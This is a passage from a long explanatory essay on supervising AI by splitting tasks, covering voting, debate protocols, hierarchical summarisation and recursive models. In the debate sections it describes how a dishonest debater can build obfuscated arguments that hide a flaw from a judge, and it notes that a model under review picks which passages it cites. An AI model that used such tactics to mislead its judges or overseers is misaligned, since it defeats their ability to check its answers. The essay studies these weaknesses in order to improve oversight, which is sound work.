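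If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 moves, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one move in a million. Without the filter, the researchers found many more such moves, especially when they repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Even with the filter, one move took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but the run would have ended if this misreading had been slightly more common.

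Besides having a known method and one right answer per step, the puzzle differs from most supervised work in that a short message contains everything the next step needs. Even after half a million moves, the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move are enough to determine the next one. Because each step has a single right answer, a program can also count votes by looking for exact matches, whereas two good summaries of a chapter will almost never match word for word.

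In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues left the method to the agents, which split multiplication problems into simpler ones and voted on both the splits and the solutions. When more votes were required, the agents got a perfect score on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. These problems still have exact answers. For open-ended work, the researchers suggest having a model decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model's errors would then affect the vote count, as with von Neumann's unreliable voters.

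Voting also does nothing for whole-level properties. Nine careful readers of pages 1–3 of the water report may all leave out the promised well.

### Following the disputed branch

Voting repeats every step, even those nobody doubts. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, directs the judge to a point on which two models disagree. One model defends an answer by dividing its argument into subclaims. The other attacks the subclaim it considers false, and the first then divides that subclaim further. This continues until the dispute is about something a person can check directly.

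*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), gives an example from code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function through that input. The second disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that it describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge has to check only a version number.

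An argument with six levels and ten subclaims under every claim has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge in a debate settles only one of them. If the judge gets such claims wrong 2% of the time, the final verdict is wrong equally often. A procedure that had to judge all million claims correctly would almost certainly fail, because the number of uncorrected errors grows with the size of the argument.

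In the ideal case, a single sound step can decide the outcome if the debaters lead the judge to the right place. Irving and his co-authors proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Perfect debaters here have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw in an argument if there is one.

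### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. This copy did not know how the debate had continued, and its answers either committed the debater to one meaning or exposed a contradiction. When the debaters are human, somebody has to stand in for the copy.

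Other debaters made only true claims that together gave a false impression, like the biographies that mixed up two people of the same name. If the debate can continue only into one of the claims, an honest opponent has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the opponent in every round choose to debate which answer is better given all the claims in that round. The debate can then cover how the claims fit together, although the judge still has to understand this.

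They found no such fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater argues in 1,000 steps that a bridge design is safe. One step is false, which invalidates the argument. The honest debater knows from a separate calculation that the bridge will fail, but neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

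If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed, a judge who checks a step at random will find it sound 99.9% of the time. The judge would have to check 500 different steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw, and 950 to have a 95% chance. An honest debater might also use 1,000 true steps to argue correctly that a bridge is safe, while an opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. The two debates look almost identical to the judge. If the judge also mistakenly rejects 1% of sound steps, a modest rate given how much human judges disagree, false alarms will be about ten times as common as real discoveries.

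Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater can pick some number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. An honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why factoring a number is harder than showing that it is not prime.

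The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. A debater built one by repeatedly choosing a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the defended answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if that answer was wrong. After many such choices, the debater had many plausible claims, several of them false, but didn't know which ones were false. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied.

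Honest arguments, too, were long and depended on many steps. Two that the researchers had expanded less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each. The largest disagreement over any claim at the bottom was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater on claims at that level, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable to expect.

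An honest expert cannot always avoid this problem by giving a shorter argument. A physicist may know the answer from experience with hundreds of similar problems, but an argument that a layperson can follow cannot rely on that experience. That argument may be so long, and so different from how the physicist thinks, that even the physicist cannot find an error in it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted only if random checks would probably expose a false argument. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument could be false only when at least 100 steps were false, 29 random checks would find a false step 95% of the time. They expect the same problem in iterated amplification, where a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer reliably.

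The evidence comes from one group's debates on a small set of questions, and the researchers do not report how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges. The debates do show that people can produce such arguments on ordinary scientific questions, which the theory alone had not shown.

### An opponent who only has to be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate removes the need for the second debater to find the flaw. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. An estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. The prover then picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the final claim is true. The prover gains a reward proportional to the estimator's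 error if it predicted the direction of the error correctly, and loses the same amount if it didn't. In earlier rounds, the prover gains or loses in the same way, based on inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

The prover could arrange the 1,000-step bridge argument in three levels, with ten subclaims under each claim. If the estimator gives the conclusion a 100% chance of being false but cannot locate the flaw, it can estimate that exactly one of the ten top subclaims is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. Each subclaim at the next level then has a 1% chance of being false, and each step at the bottom has a 0.1% chance. These estimates are consistent with one another and with the verdict that the bridge is unsafe.

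The prover can pick a step at the bottom and say that the 99.9% probability of its being true is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the step is true and the prover gains 0.001. In the remaining case it is false and the prover loses 0.999. The gains and the loss cancel out, so a prover who cannot locate the flaw gains nothing on average from hiding it.

A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all 1,000 steps are true. An honest prover then gains only 0.001, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the bridge. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has the wrong truth value with probability at most ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the argument depends on any one subclaim.

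Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, removing the majority would mean overturning at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. The table compares this with less stable arguments from 99 studies.

| What the conclusion requires | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 studies are right | Any one | 99 |
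| A majority, with 50 in favour | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| A majority, with two thirds in favour | About a quarter of those in favour | about 4 |

An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument can always expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ over *d* levels. If the prover lies, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward close to zero, even if the dishonest argument is unstable. However, the protocol rejects a true answer if the only available argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, but it excludes the bridge argument and most mathematical proofs, in which every step has to be right. For mathematics, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and leaving less exact claims to debate.

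In theory, the guarantee against lying may require a very large estimator, because the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. For the 99 studies it has 90 digits, so a prover would have to group them into a tree with few branches at each point, and the groups would also have to be stable. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would find one. It constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because every step requires the correct answers.

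An earlier preprint of the theory defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. The revised paper still lists systematic human errors and debaters who hide information in their subclaims as unsolved problems.

### Random checks on stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. The first debater states which subclaims are true. The second may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, and wins at once if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

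For the drug studies, the second debater picks one of the favourable studies. If the majority claim is false, at least a quarter of those studies must be misreported, so the debater has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. Over *d* levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ at 4, this minimum is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions catch a lie 95% of the time. If the conclusion depended on all 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the chance would be about one in a million.

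The second debater does not have to know which subclaims are false, or even produce well-calibrated probabilities. The guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But the range of arguments is the same as before. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, finding an error reliably takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. To get past this limit, a protocol would have to use some further structure in how people judge.

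This is close to what Barnes and Christiano concluded from their experiments, but it adds an exact measure of robustness. It leaves open how many important questions have robust arguments, especially when the supporting studies share a premise.

The theorem also assumes a judge who never errs. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of final claims. In the example with a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, an honest debater loses 5% of debates and a lying one may lose only 6.4%. Developers would need many more than 190 repetitions to tell the two apart. They could instead use several judges for each final claim, but this helps only if the judges' mistakes are independent.

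### Tests in 2026

Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate and describe their study, *When Debate Fails*, as the first complete test of the protocol. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged in place of a human. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned after every round to match its probabilities to the judge's verdicts, and the prover learned from its rewards after every fifth round.

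The training did not make the debates truthful or reliable. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory, which describes the best strategies, and gradient-based training, which may never reach them. They argue that the small scale of the experiment is not the only reason.

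That gap is real, as the proof's unusable construction suggests, but this experiment is weak evidence about how much it matters for capable models. A model with a billion parameters may not be able to divide an argument sensibly. In the comparison without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. The prover had at most 20 updates. To reflect the stability requirement, the researchers took a majority of several checks on each final claim, which makes the verdict on that claim more reliable but leaves the argument above it just as dependent on single steps.

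Stronger models have given better results in simpler forms of debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate on code, logic and mathematics with consultancy, in which a single model tries to convince the judge. Debate did better when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, all since superseded. Doing better than consultancy does not show that the judge could find a flaw that neither debater could locate, so obfuscated arguments remain a problem even where debate helps.

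## Giving the parts more context

Voting and debate can correct a wrong answer to a subtask, but they cannot recover a fact that the subtask had no reason to report or that nobody could have known from one part alone. To catch such facts, whoever works on the parts has to see more of the whole. Wu and colleagues provided some of this context by giving their model earlier summaries along with each section of a book. Other remedies go further, from adding one sentence to every prompt to giving a model the full text.

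### Telling every part the question

An overseer who already has a question can put it in every prompt, so that whoever summarises a leaf can look for relevant details. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale with their book model. At each step of the tree, they told the model to answer the question from the text it was given or, if it found no answer, to summarise whatever was relevant. They ran 100 such trees with questions from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts, and judged for themselves whether the text at the root contained the answer.

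With the question in the prompts, the final text correctly answered 29 of the 100 questions and partly answered or implied the answer to another 8. Ordinary summaries correctly answered 10 and partly answered or implied the answer to another 12. The method was otherwise the same, so the gain probably came from using the question to decide what to keep. The 63 failures are harder to interpret because a substantial share of the questions in the collection seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied.

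This method requires a new pass through the tree for each question. An average book took about 224 model calls, so 30 questions would take about 6,700. With an ordinary summary, the model builds the tree once and then needs only one short call per question.

Telling readers the question in advance prevents several kinds of loss, such as the evacuation plan missing from the ferry manual or the many small payments to one firm. But readers cannot always tell from the question which details are relevant. A person reading only chapter 2 to help find out who fired the shot has no reason to mention that the gardener is left-handed. Somebody would have to reach chapter 30 to learn that this matters, and then send a second question through the tree.

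Giving a model the question also doesn't supply context from distant parts of the text. A model looking for marriage proposals in *Pride and Prejudice* will still misread the invitation to dance if it sees only that passage. An overseer who wants to know whether anything is wrong with a report has no specific question to pass down.

### Carrying passages up the tree

A merge works from summaries, so it cannot tell when one of them misreports the source. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, sent original passages up the tree along with the summaries. They cut each text into chunks of 8,000 tokens, had a model summarise each chunk, and kept passages from it that were about as long as the summary. They chose the passages in three ways:

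- **Extract:** a separate model, trained to pick out important sentences, selects up to 20.
- **Retrieve:** a keyword search uses the summary as its query and returns the passages of 100 tokens that match it best.
- **Cite:** the model cites passages after each sentence of its summary, and the system keeps the ones it cites most.

They also compared two ways of using the passages during merging. In the "support" versions, the model reads both the lower summaries and the passages. In the "replace" versions, it reads only the passages.

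Ou and Lapata tested all six combinations on 151 sets of documents from US federal court cases and 194 books published after 2022. Every text was longer than 100,000 tokens and had an expert-written summary. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B. The source score (AlignScore) estimates how well the original text supports the model's summary. The reference score (PRISMA) is high only if the model's summary and the expert's each contain most of the other's facts.

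| Method | Legal, source | Legal, reference | Books, source | Books, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, text cut to 128,000 tokens | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging with citations but no passages | 82.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Extract, support | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve, support | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cite, support | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |
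| Extract, replace | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve, replace | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Cite, replace | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |

For books, the method with the highest source score has the lowest reference score. The replace versions get high source scores partly because a model that writes its summary directly from the novel's sentences tends to stay close to them, and the source score does not fall if the summary leaves out most of the plot. Ou and Lapata read these summaries and found that many dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. Original passages also use more words per event than summaries do, so the same number of tokens covers fewer events. Giving the smaller Llama model 32,000 tokens of passages per merge instead of 8,000 raised the reference score of retrieve-and-replace on books from 23.3 to 27.9. Given both summaries and passages, the same model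 scored 38.4 with only 8,000 tokens.

The support versions with extraction and retrieval had modestly higher reference scores than ordinary merging, by 1.5 to 3.4 points with the larger model and 0.6 to 2 points with the smaller. The citing version scored lower than ordinary merging with both models. Ou and Lapata explain that accurate citations are hard to generate because the model has to follow complex instructions.

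They also checked the larger model's summaries of one novel claim by claim. The book supported 73% of the claims in the extract-and-support summary, 59% of those from ordinary merging, and 49% of those from extract-and-replace. This order agrees with the reference scores but contradicts the source scores. However, the first two percentages fit 16 and 13 supported claims out of 22, so extract-and-support's lead over ordinary merging may be three claims.

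If a leaf summary of the water report gives the flow rate as 40 litres per second, a passage with the correct figure of 400 lets the next model fix the error. The method is much weaker against omissions, because it selects passages that resemble a summary. The keyword search will return the sentence about the promised well only if the summary mentions something similar. The extracting model learned what is important from summaries of single chunks, so it will tend to skip the minor details that those summaries omit. The higher levels also receive only passages kept at the level below, so a passage dropped at a leaf never returns.

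### Revising the split by hand

The methods so far keep the same way of splitting a task even when it turns out to be bad. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for people to improve the split, developed by Ought, the group behind the film review experiment. A developer starts with the simplest split that might work and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through a record of every model call to find the subtask that failed. They then split that subtask further, give it more context or reword its instructions, and run the examples again.

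One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and what the placebo consisted of. The first version selected the most relevant paragraph of the paper and answered from that. It correctly identified whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials. All 14 mistakes were on trials that did have one, and in ten of them the selected paragraph contained no sign of it. Reppert and colleagues therefore had the model answer the question for every paragraph and combined the answers, which raised accuracy to 98%. Descriptions of the placebo were often scattered through the paper, so to describe the placebo, the model was given several of the most relevant paragraphs at once. This raised the share of correct descriptions from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials.

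The records also helped to distinguish errors caused by splitting the task from errors in reading. On another task, reporting how well participants had kept to their treatment, the first version was right 53% of the time. It often reported that a paper gave no information on this when the paper did, and all 51 of these mistakes came from selecting the wrong paragraph. When the researchers supplied the right passages, the same model reached 77%. Their best revised version reached 70%. On questions about language-processing papers, revision raised accuracy from 38% to 69%.

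Developers can use inspection to repair any loss they can recognise, including the loss of faint signs spread over many paragraphs. However, Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers to compare with. An overseer who does not know the answer cannot tell which runs failed or which records to open. They can only revise the split on similar tasks with known answers and hope that it also works on the new task. The revised split did work on test papers that the developers had not used for revision, but these were of the same kind.

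### Letting the model choose the parts

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to split the text and change its approach as it works. Their system stores the text in a programming environment. At first the model receives little more than the text's length, its opening words and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code to search the text, cut out pieces and call a language model on them. It can store the answers, look at a short excerpt of the results and decide what to read next. The models it calls answer directly at depth 1, but at greater depths they can also write code and call further models.

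The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the calls.

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Repeated summarising | Code without calls | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about codebases | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44 | 46 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
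| Finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 76 |

The first two rows are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 reads, because many or all of those inputs exceeded its window of 272,000 tokens. The last row is better evidence. Its 32,000 tokens fit easily, but the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries, and GPT-5 failed almost completely. With recursion, a program can have models label the entries one by one, keep the exact labels and compare all the pairs. This preserves a relation between distant parts that separate summaries would lose. Similarly, Chu and Shen's model succeeded once it received the specifications themselves instead of probabilities.

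The model can also return to earlier text, which a fixed tree does not allow. If it learns in chapter 30 that the killer was left-handed, it can search chapter 2 for the gardener. But each call still returns only its answer, as in the trained version described in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), so the model does not receive anything it did not ask about.

Splitting a task well is a separate skill from solving its parts. Zhang and colleagues found that models often recovered from a bad first attempt, but that it still affected the final score. They also tested GPT-5.2 on hard reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. It solved 39% alone, 51% with recursion and 66% when the researchers added hints on how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints lowered its score from 26% to 6%. Adding hints raised it to 32%, so the model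 could evidently solve many of the parts but could not identify them by itself.

Errors can compound here too. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, did worse at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1 on three of the four tasks in the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent coding mistakes, which carry over to the models it calls at greater depths.

An independent repetition by Wang (2026), *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found less favourable results with two other models and shorter inputs. On the labelling and counting task, Kimi K2 scored 87 alone, 60 at depth 1 and 55 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 always found a number hidden in a long text when it read the text directly, but only 70% of the time at depth 2. In one case, the question asked which "magic numbers" the text mentioned, and the model listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. DeepSeek's score on the counting task rose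 from 0 to 42 with recursion, but it scored 0 without recursion because its answers were in the wrong format. Wang ran each condition once with 20 examples, so the exact figures mean little. The results fit the earlier finding that splitting helps only where a model reads the whole text badly.

Newer models do well with a simpler form of selective reading. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored long inputs as files and gave models ordinary commands for searching and reading them. When the record of this work grew too long, the model condensed it and started afresh. Across seven sets of long-input tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points worse and 40 points better than when it received the full input, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points better. The models did not process much more text when the documents were longer, which suggests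 that most answers depended on a small part of the input.

All these tasks come with a question, and most have a short answer, so they provide no evidence about summarising a novel or noticing a contradiction that nobody has asked about. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may need a long context. They also point out that condensing loses information. For example, an agent that tosses coins and keeps only a summary will eventually be unable to say how the tenth toss came out. They propose keeping the full record on file, which works as long as the agent knows that it needs to consult it.

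### Reading everything at once

A model that reads the whole text doesn't rely on messages that might leave something out. It can still fail to use what it has read, and how often it does depends heavily on the task.

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding a fact in a long text from tracking something that changes throughout it. They gave five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models were close to perfect at finding facts, but often did no better than naive strategies at following balls under swapped cups, coins moving between piles, or buy and sell orders in a market. Across the study's wider range of models and tasks, some scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while fact-finding stayed fairly steady.

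The researchers told the models not to write code, because code would have made the cups task easy. Yen and colleagues argue that less structured work requires this kind of tracking without code. That seems right for supervision, since no short program can follow a character's shifting loyalties through a novel. One of their tasks also resembles real code review. The model reads a sequence of changes to a codebase and must find two that are in the wrong order.

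Other results from 2026 also show that length alone does not determine reliability. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on many inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply when the tasks got harder. Short inputs can also cause problems. According to *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made the least use of evidence in the middle of a text when the text was only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

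Newer models may do better than all of these. Better training could help a model notice a fact that it has read but overlooked, though not one that never reached the root of a tree. A second model with the same text might also find the overlooked fact.

### What the overseer can still check

Even if a model could read the whole text perfectly, the human overseer would still have to judge its account of a text they have not read. A single pass also lacks the lower-level summaries that a task tree provides for tracing mistakes.

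The usual substitute is to have the model cite a passage for every claim. If a summary makes 30 claims and each passage is 100 words long, the overseer can read all the passages in about 12 minutes. Ou and Lapata quote a cost of $200 to $250 for checking claims about one book without such references, excluding reading time.

Citations work well for a claim that one passage can settle. If a model gives a flow rate as 40 litres per second and cites page 5, an overseer can turn to that page and see that the figure is 400. Citations work less well when the passage itself needs context, as Ought's judges found with the "rich kids" who turned out to be in their twenties. Claims about a whole book, such as its style, have no single passage to cite. The model under review also chooses which passages to cite.

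Reading some pages at random avoids that dependence, but it rarely uncovers problems that involve two distant places. Suppose the overseer of the water report reads three of its twelve pages, chosen at random. They have a 1 in 4 chance of reading page 5, which gives the flow rate, but only a 1 in 22 chance of reading both page 2, which promises the well, and page 11, which includes no money for it.

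A model that has read the whole report can do much better if it notices the problem and says so, because the overseer can then confirm it by reading only pages 2 and 11, and they have time for three pages. But if the model does not mention the well, every citation in its summary may still be correct, and the overseer has no reason to open either page. A second model could search for omissions and cite the pages that prove them. The overseer could check each omission it reported, but if it reported none, they could not tell whether the second model had missed the well too.

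## Whether hard tasks can be divided at all

All of these remedies take for granted that a good split of the task exists and that somebody can find it. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that for the problems that matter most, people usually cannot. He called his argument a rant and said it expressed his intuitions, not his considered judgement, but it drew detailed replies. It has three premises:

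- Supervising advanced AI by task decomposition works only if people can divide nearly every subproblem they meet on the way.
- Companies and other organisations show that people divide much of their intellectual work badly.
- The proposed task trees consist of people, or of models that imitate people, so they will have the same difficulty.

### An unlimited tree of people

Wentworth mainly criticised HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised form of iterated amplification that Christiano described in 2016. In this thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine himself. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Each copy has little time, but the number of copies is unlimited.

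Nobody could build this tree, but it matters because iterated amplification trains a model to approximate it. If the whole tree couldn't answer a question, the model probably couldn't either. In the basic version of the tree, the copies exchange only questions and answers. In a stronger version, they can also talk to one another directly and use a shared memory.

Whether the tree achieves more than a single Hugh depends on how hard the problem is to split. Let *n* be the hours one person would need for the whole problem, and let *d*(*n*) be the hours the person at the top needs to split it and combine the answers, assuming the answers are good. The table shows the largest problem the tree can handle under three invented assumptions about *d*(*n*).

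| Time needed at the top, *d*(*n*) | If each copy has one hour | If each copy has two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Always half an hour | No limit | No limit |
| log₂(*n*)/10 | 1,024 hours, or half a working year | About a million hours, or 500 working years |
| *n*/10 | 10 hours | 20 hours |

In the last row, the tree is nearly useless. A problem that would take one person 1,000 hours takes 100 hours just to split, because whoever splits it has to understand most of it first. Wentworth in effect believes that many important problems are like this, while supporters of HCH hope they are like those in the first two rows.

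### How much has to divide

Wentworth accepts that a great deal of work divides well, as in production lines and in competitive markets where firms make interchangeable parts without knowing what they are for. He is also more hopeful about dividing mathematics than anything that involves the physical world. But he thinks a plan to align AI by dividing up the work will run into very many subproblems, and that the plan can fail if people cannot split even one of them without missing a crucial consideration. If each subproblem has an independent 99% chance of dividing well, the chance that all 500 subproblems in a project do is under 1%.

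This premise is too strong. A subproblem that nobody can split does no harm if one person can solve it in the time available. The dangerous subproblems are both indivisible and too big for one person. How many there are depends on how much time and context each person gets, so Wentworth's argument is much stronger against ten-minute pieces than against month-long ones.

The assumption that hard tasks can be divided can also be weaker if the overseer splits only the judging of an answer, not the work of finding it. A proof that took a mathematician years to find may consist of lines that others can check one at a time. In HCH, the person at the top has to choose a split before understanding the problem, whereas in debate a model that already understands the problem chooses the split and the judge only has to follow it. Debate therefore requires that a good split of the argument for the right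 answer exists and that the model can find it, but a person who doesn't understand the problem doesn't need to be able to find it.

Wentworth also criticized debate, comparing it to an extremely long jury trial. But his examples from companies are mostly about producing things, so they are weaker evidence about judging. Experiments on judging itself provide better evidence. In experiments with film reviews and physics problems, for example, splitting an argument often hid its flaw.

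### What companies show

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. He says he has seen the same with product designers who can program and with borrowers who understand mortgages. He argues that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution.

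Wentworth directed these examples at Ajeya Cotra's proposal for "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get expert-level work out of a model that knows more than they do. Cotra had treated the outcome as an open question, but Wentworth considered it predictable. One critic replied that sandwiching is a way to test any method of supervision, and that participants need not divide the task.

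An engineer in the same discussion explained why his teams could not split their work finely. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only by talking to each other constantly until they all understood much of the whole project. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip might disappear once somebody realised the customer needed something slightly different. He thought replacing the ten people with 100 who each had a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

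Others pointed out that large companies achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth replied that 100 people will of course get more done in a month than one person. Task decomposition requires them to do this without anybody taking on a large part of the work. Employees usually spend months or years learning about a project, so the success of companies is poor evidence that an hour per person would be enough. For the same reason, their failures do not show that larger pieces would fail. Both sides relied on anecdotes and general impressions, and nobody measured how much work was lost to bad splits.

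### Copies of one person

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected to the third premise. People in real organisations have different interests, and their time is expensive. Economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient depend on those differences, and most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear if everybody wanted the same thing. Copies of one person would have the same interests, and HCH has unlimited free labour, so it could add as many coordinators as it needed.

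Wentworth answered that the main obstacle is information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who nearly all wanted the company to succeed but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. One reason was that credit assignment, or working out whose contribution caused a success or a failure, was difficult. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* describes a simpler case, an attempt to find out whether the deposits in ageing arteries are old ones that keep growing or new ones that keep replacing each other. Thousands of people could probably have answered easily and gladly, but a clear answer was still hard to find.

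Prices can help pass on such information even among people who trust each other. Another participant in the discussion had lived in a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. They eventually agreed that anyone could do anything, but had to pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Everybody reported their risks honestly. The negotiations had been exhausting because nobody knew how much an activity was worth to someone else, and with the charge they no longer needed to know.

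Wei Dai accepted this but thought that dishonesty would add a further difficulty, and that coordination need not be a problem in a tree with unlimited labour, even if it takes a lot of work. He said Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited labour would still not be enough.

The limits on messages offer part of an explanation. Even copies with shared goals would miss that the water report's budget has no money for the promised well, because the copies who read those two pages have no reason to mention either detail. A million more copies would not help if they too saw only short summaries. They might help if they could go back and ask about every pair of pages, but a 12-page report has only 66 pairs, while a 500-page book has about 125,000. Extra copies can therefore make up for some of the lost information, provided that somebody knows which comparisons to ask for or the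 tree has enough copies to make them all.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that a tree of copies could use a much better procedure than a company, because a developer has to work out a procedure for one model only once, while a company has to teach its procedures to every employee. Wentworth agreed that this was a real advantage, but said that proposals should make more use of it and that researchers should test it on people now. Shah also noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, or about 10³⁰. Such a tree could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth was unimpressed, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse with size.

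They hardly disagreed about small groups. Both expected a team of copies of themselves to do much better than one copy. Wentworth imagined his copies working in small teams, talking freely, offering rewards for solutions, and refusing to form a bureaucracy.

### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth also feared that large trees would favour persuasive messages over true ones. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores the assigned question and answers that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, each person above may pass it on. They all mean well, but at every level people pass on the messages they find hardest to leave out.

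This effect could raise false alarms from 0.01% of the messages at the bottom of a tree to about 60% at the top. Suppose the tree has a million leaves and six composition steps between each leaf and the root. One leaf in 10,000 sends a false alarm, and the rest send ordinary findings. If people pass on each ordinary finding with probability 1/10 at each step, about one reaches the final answer on average (999,900 × 0.1⁶). If they pass on each alarm with probability 1/2, about 1.6 of the 100 alarms reach it (100 × 0.5⁶).

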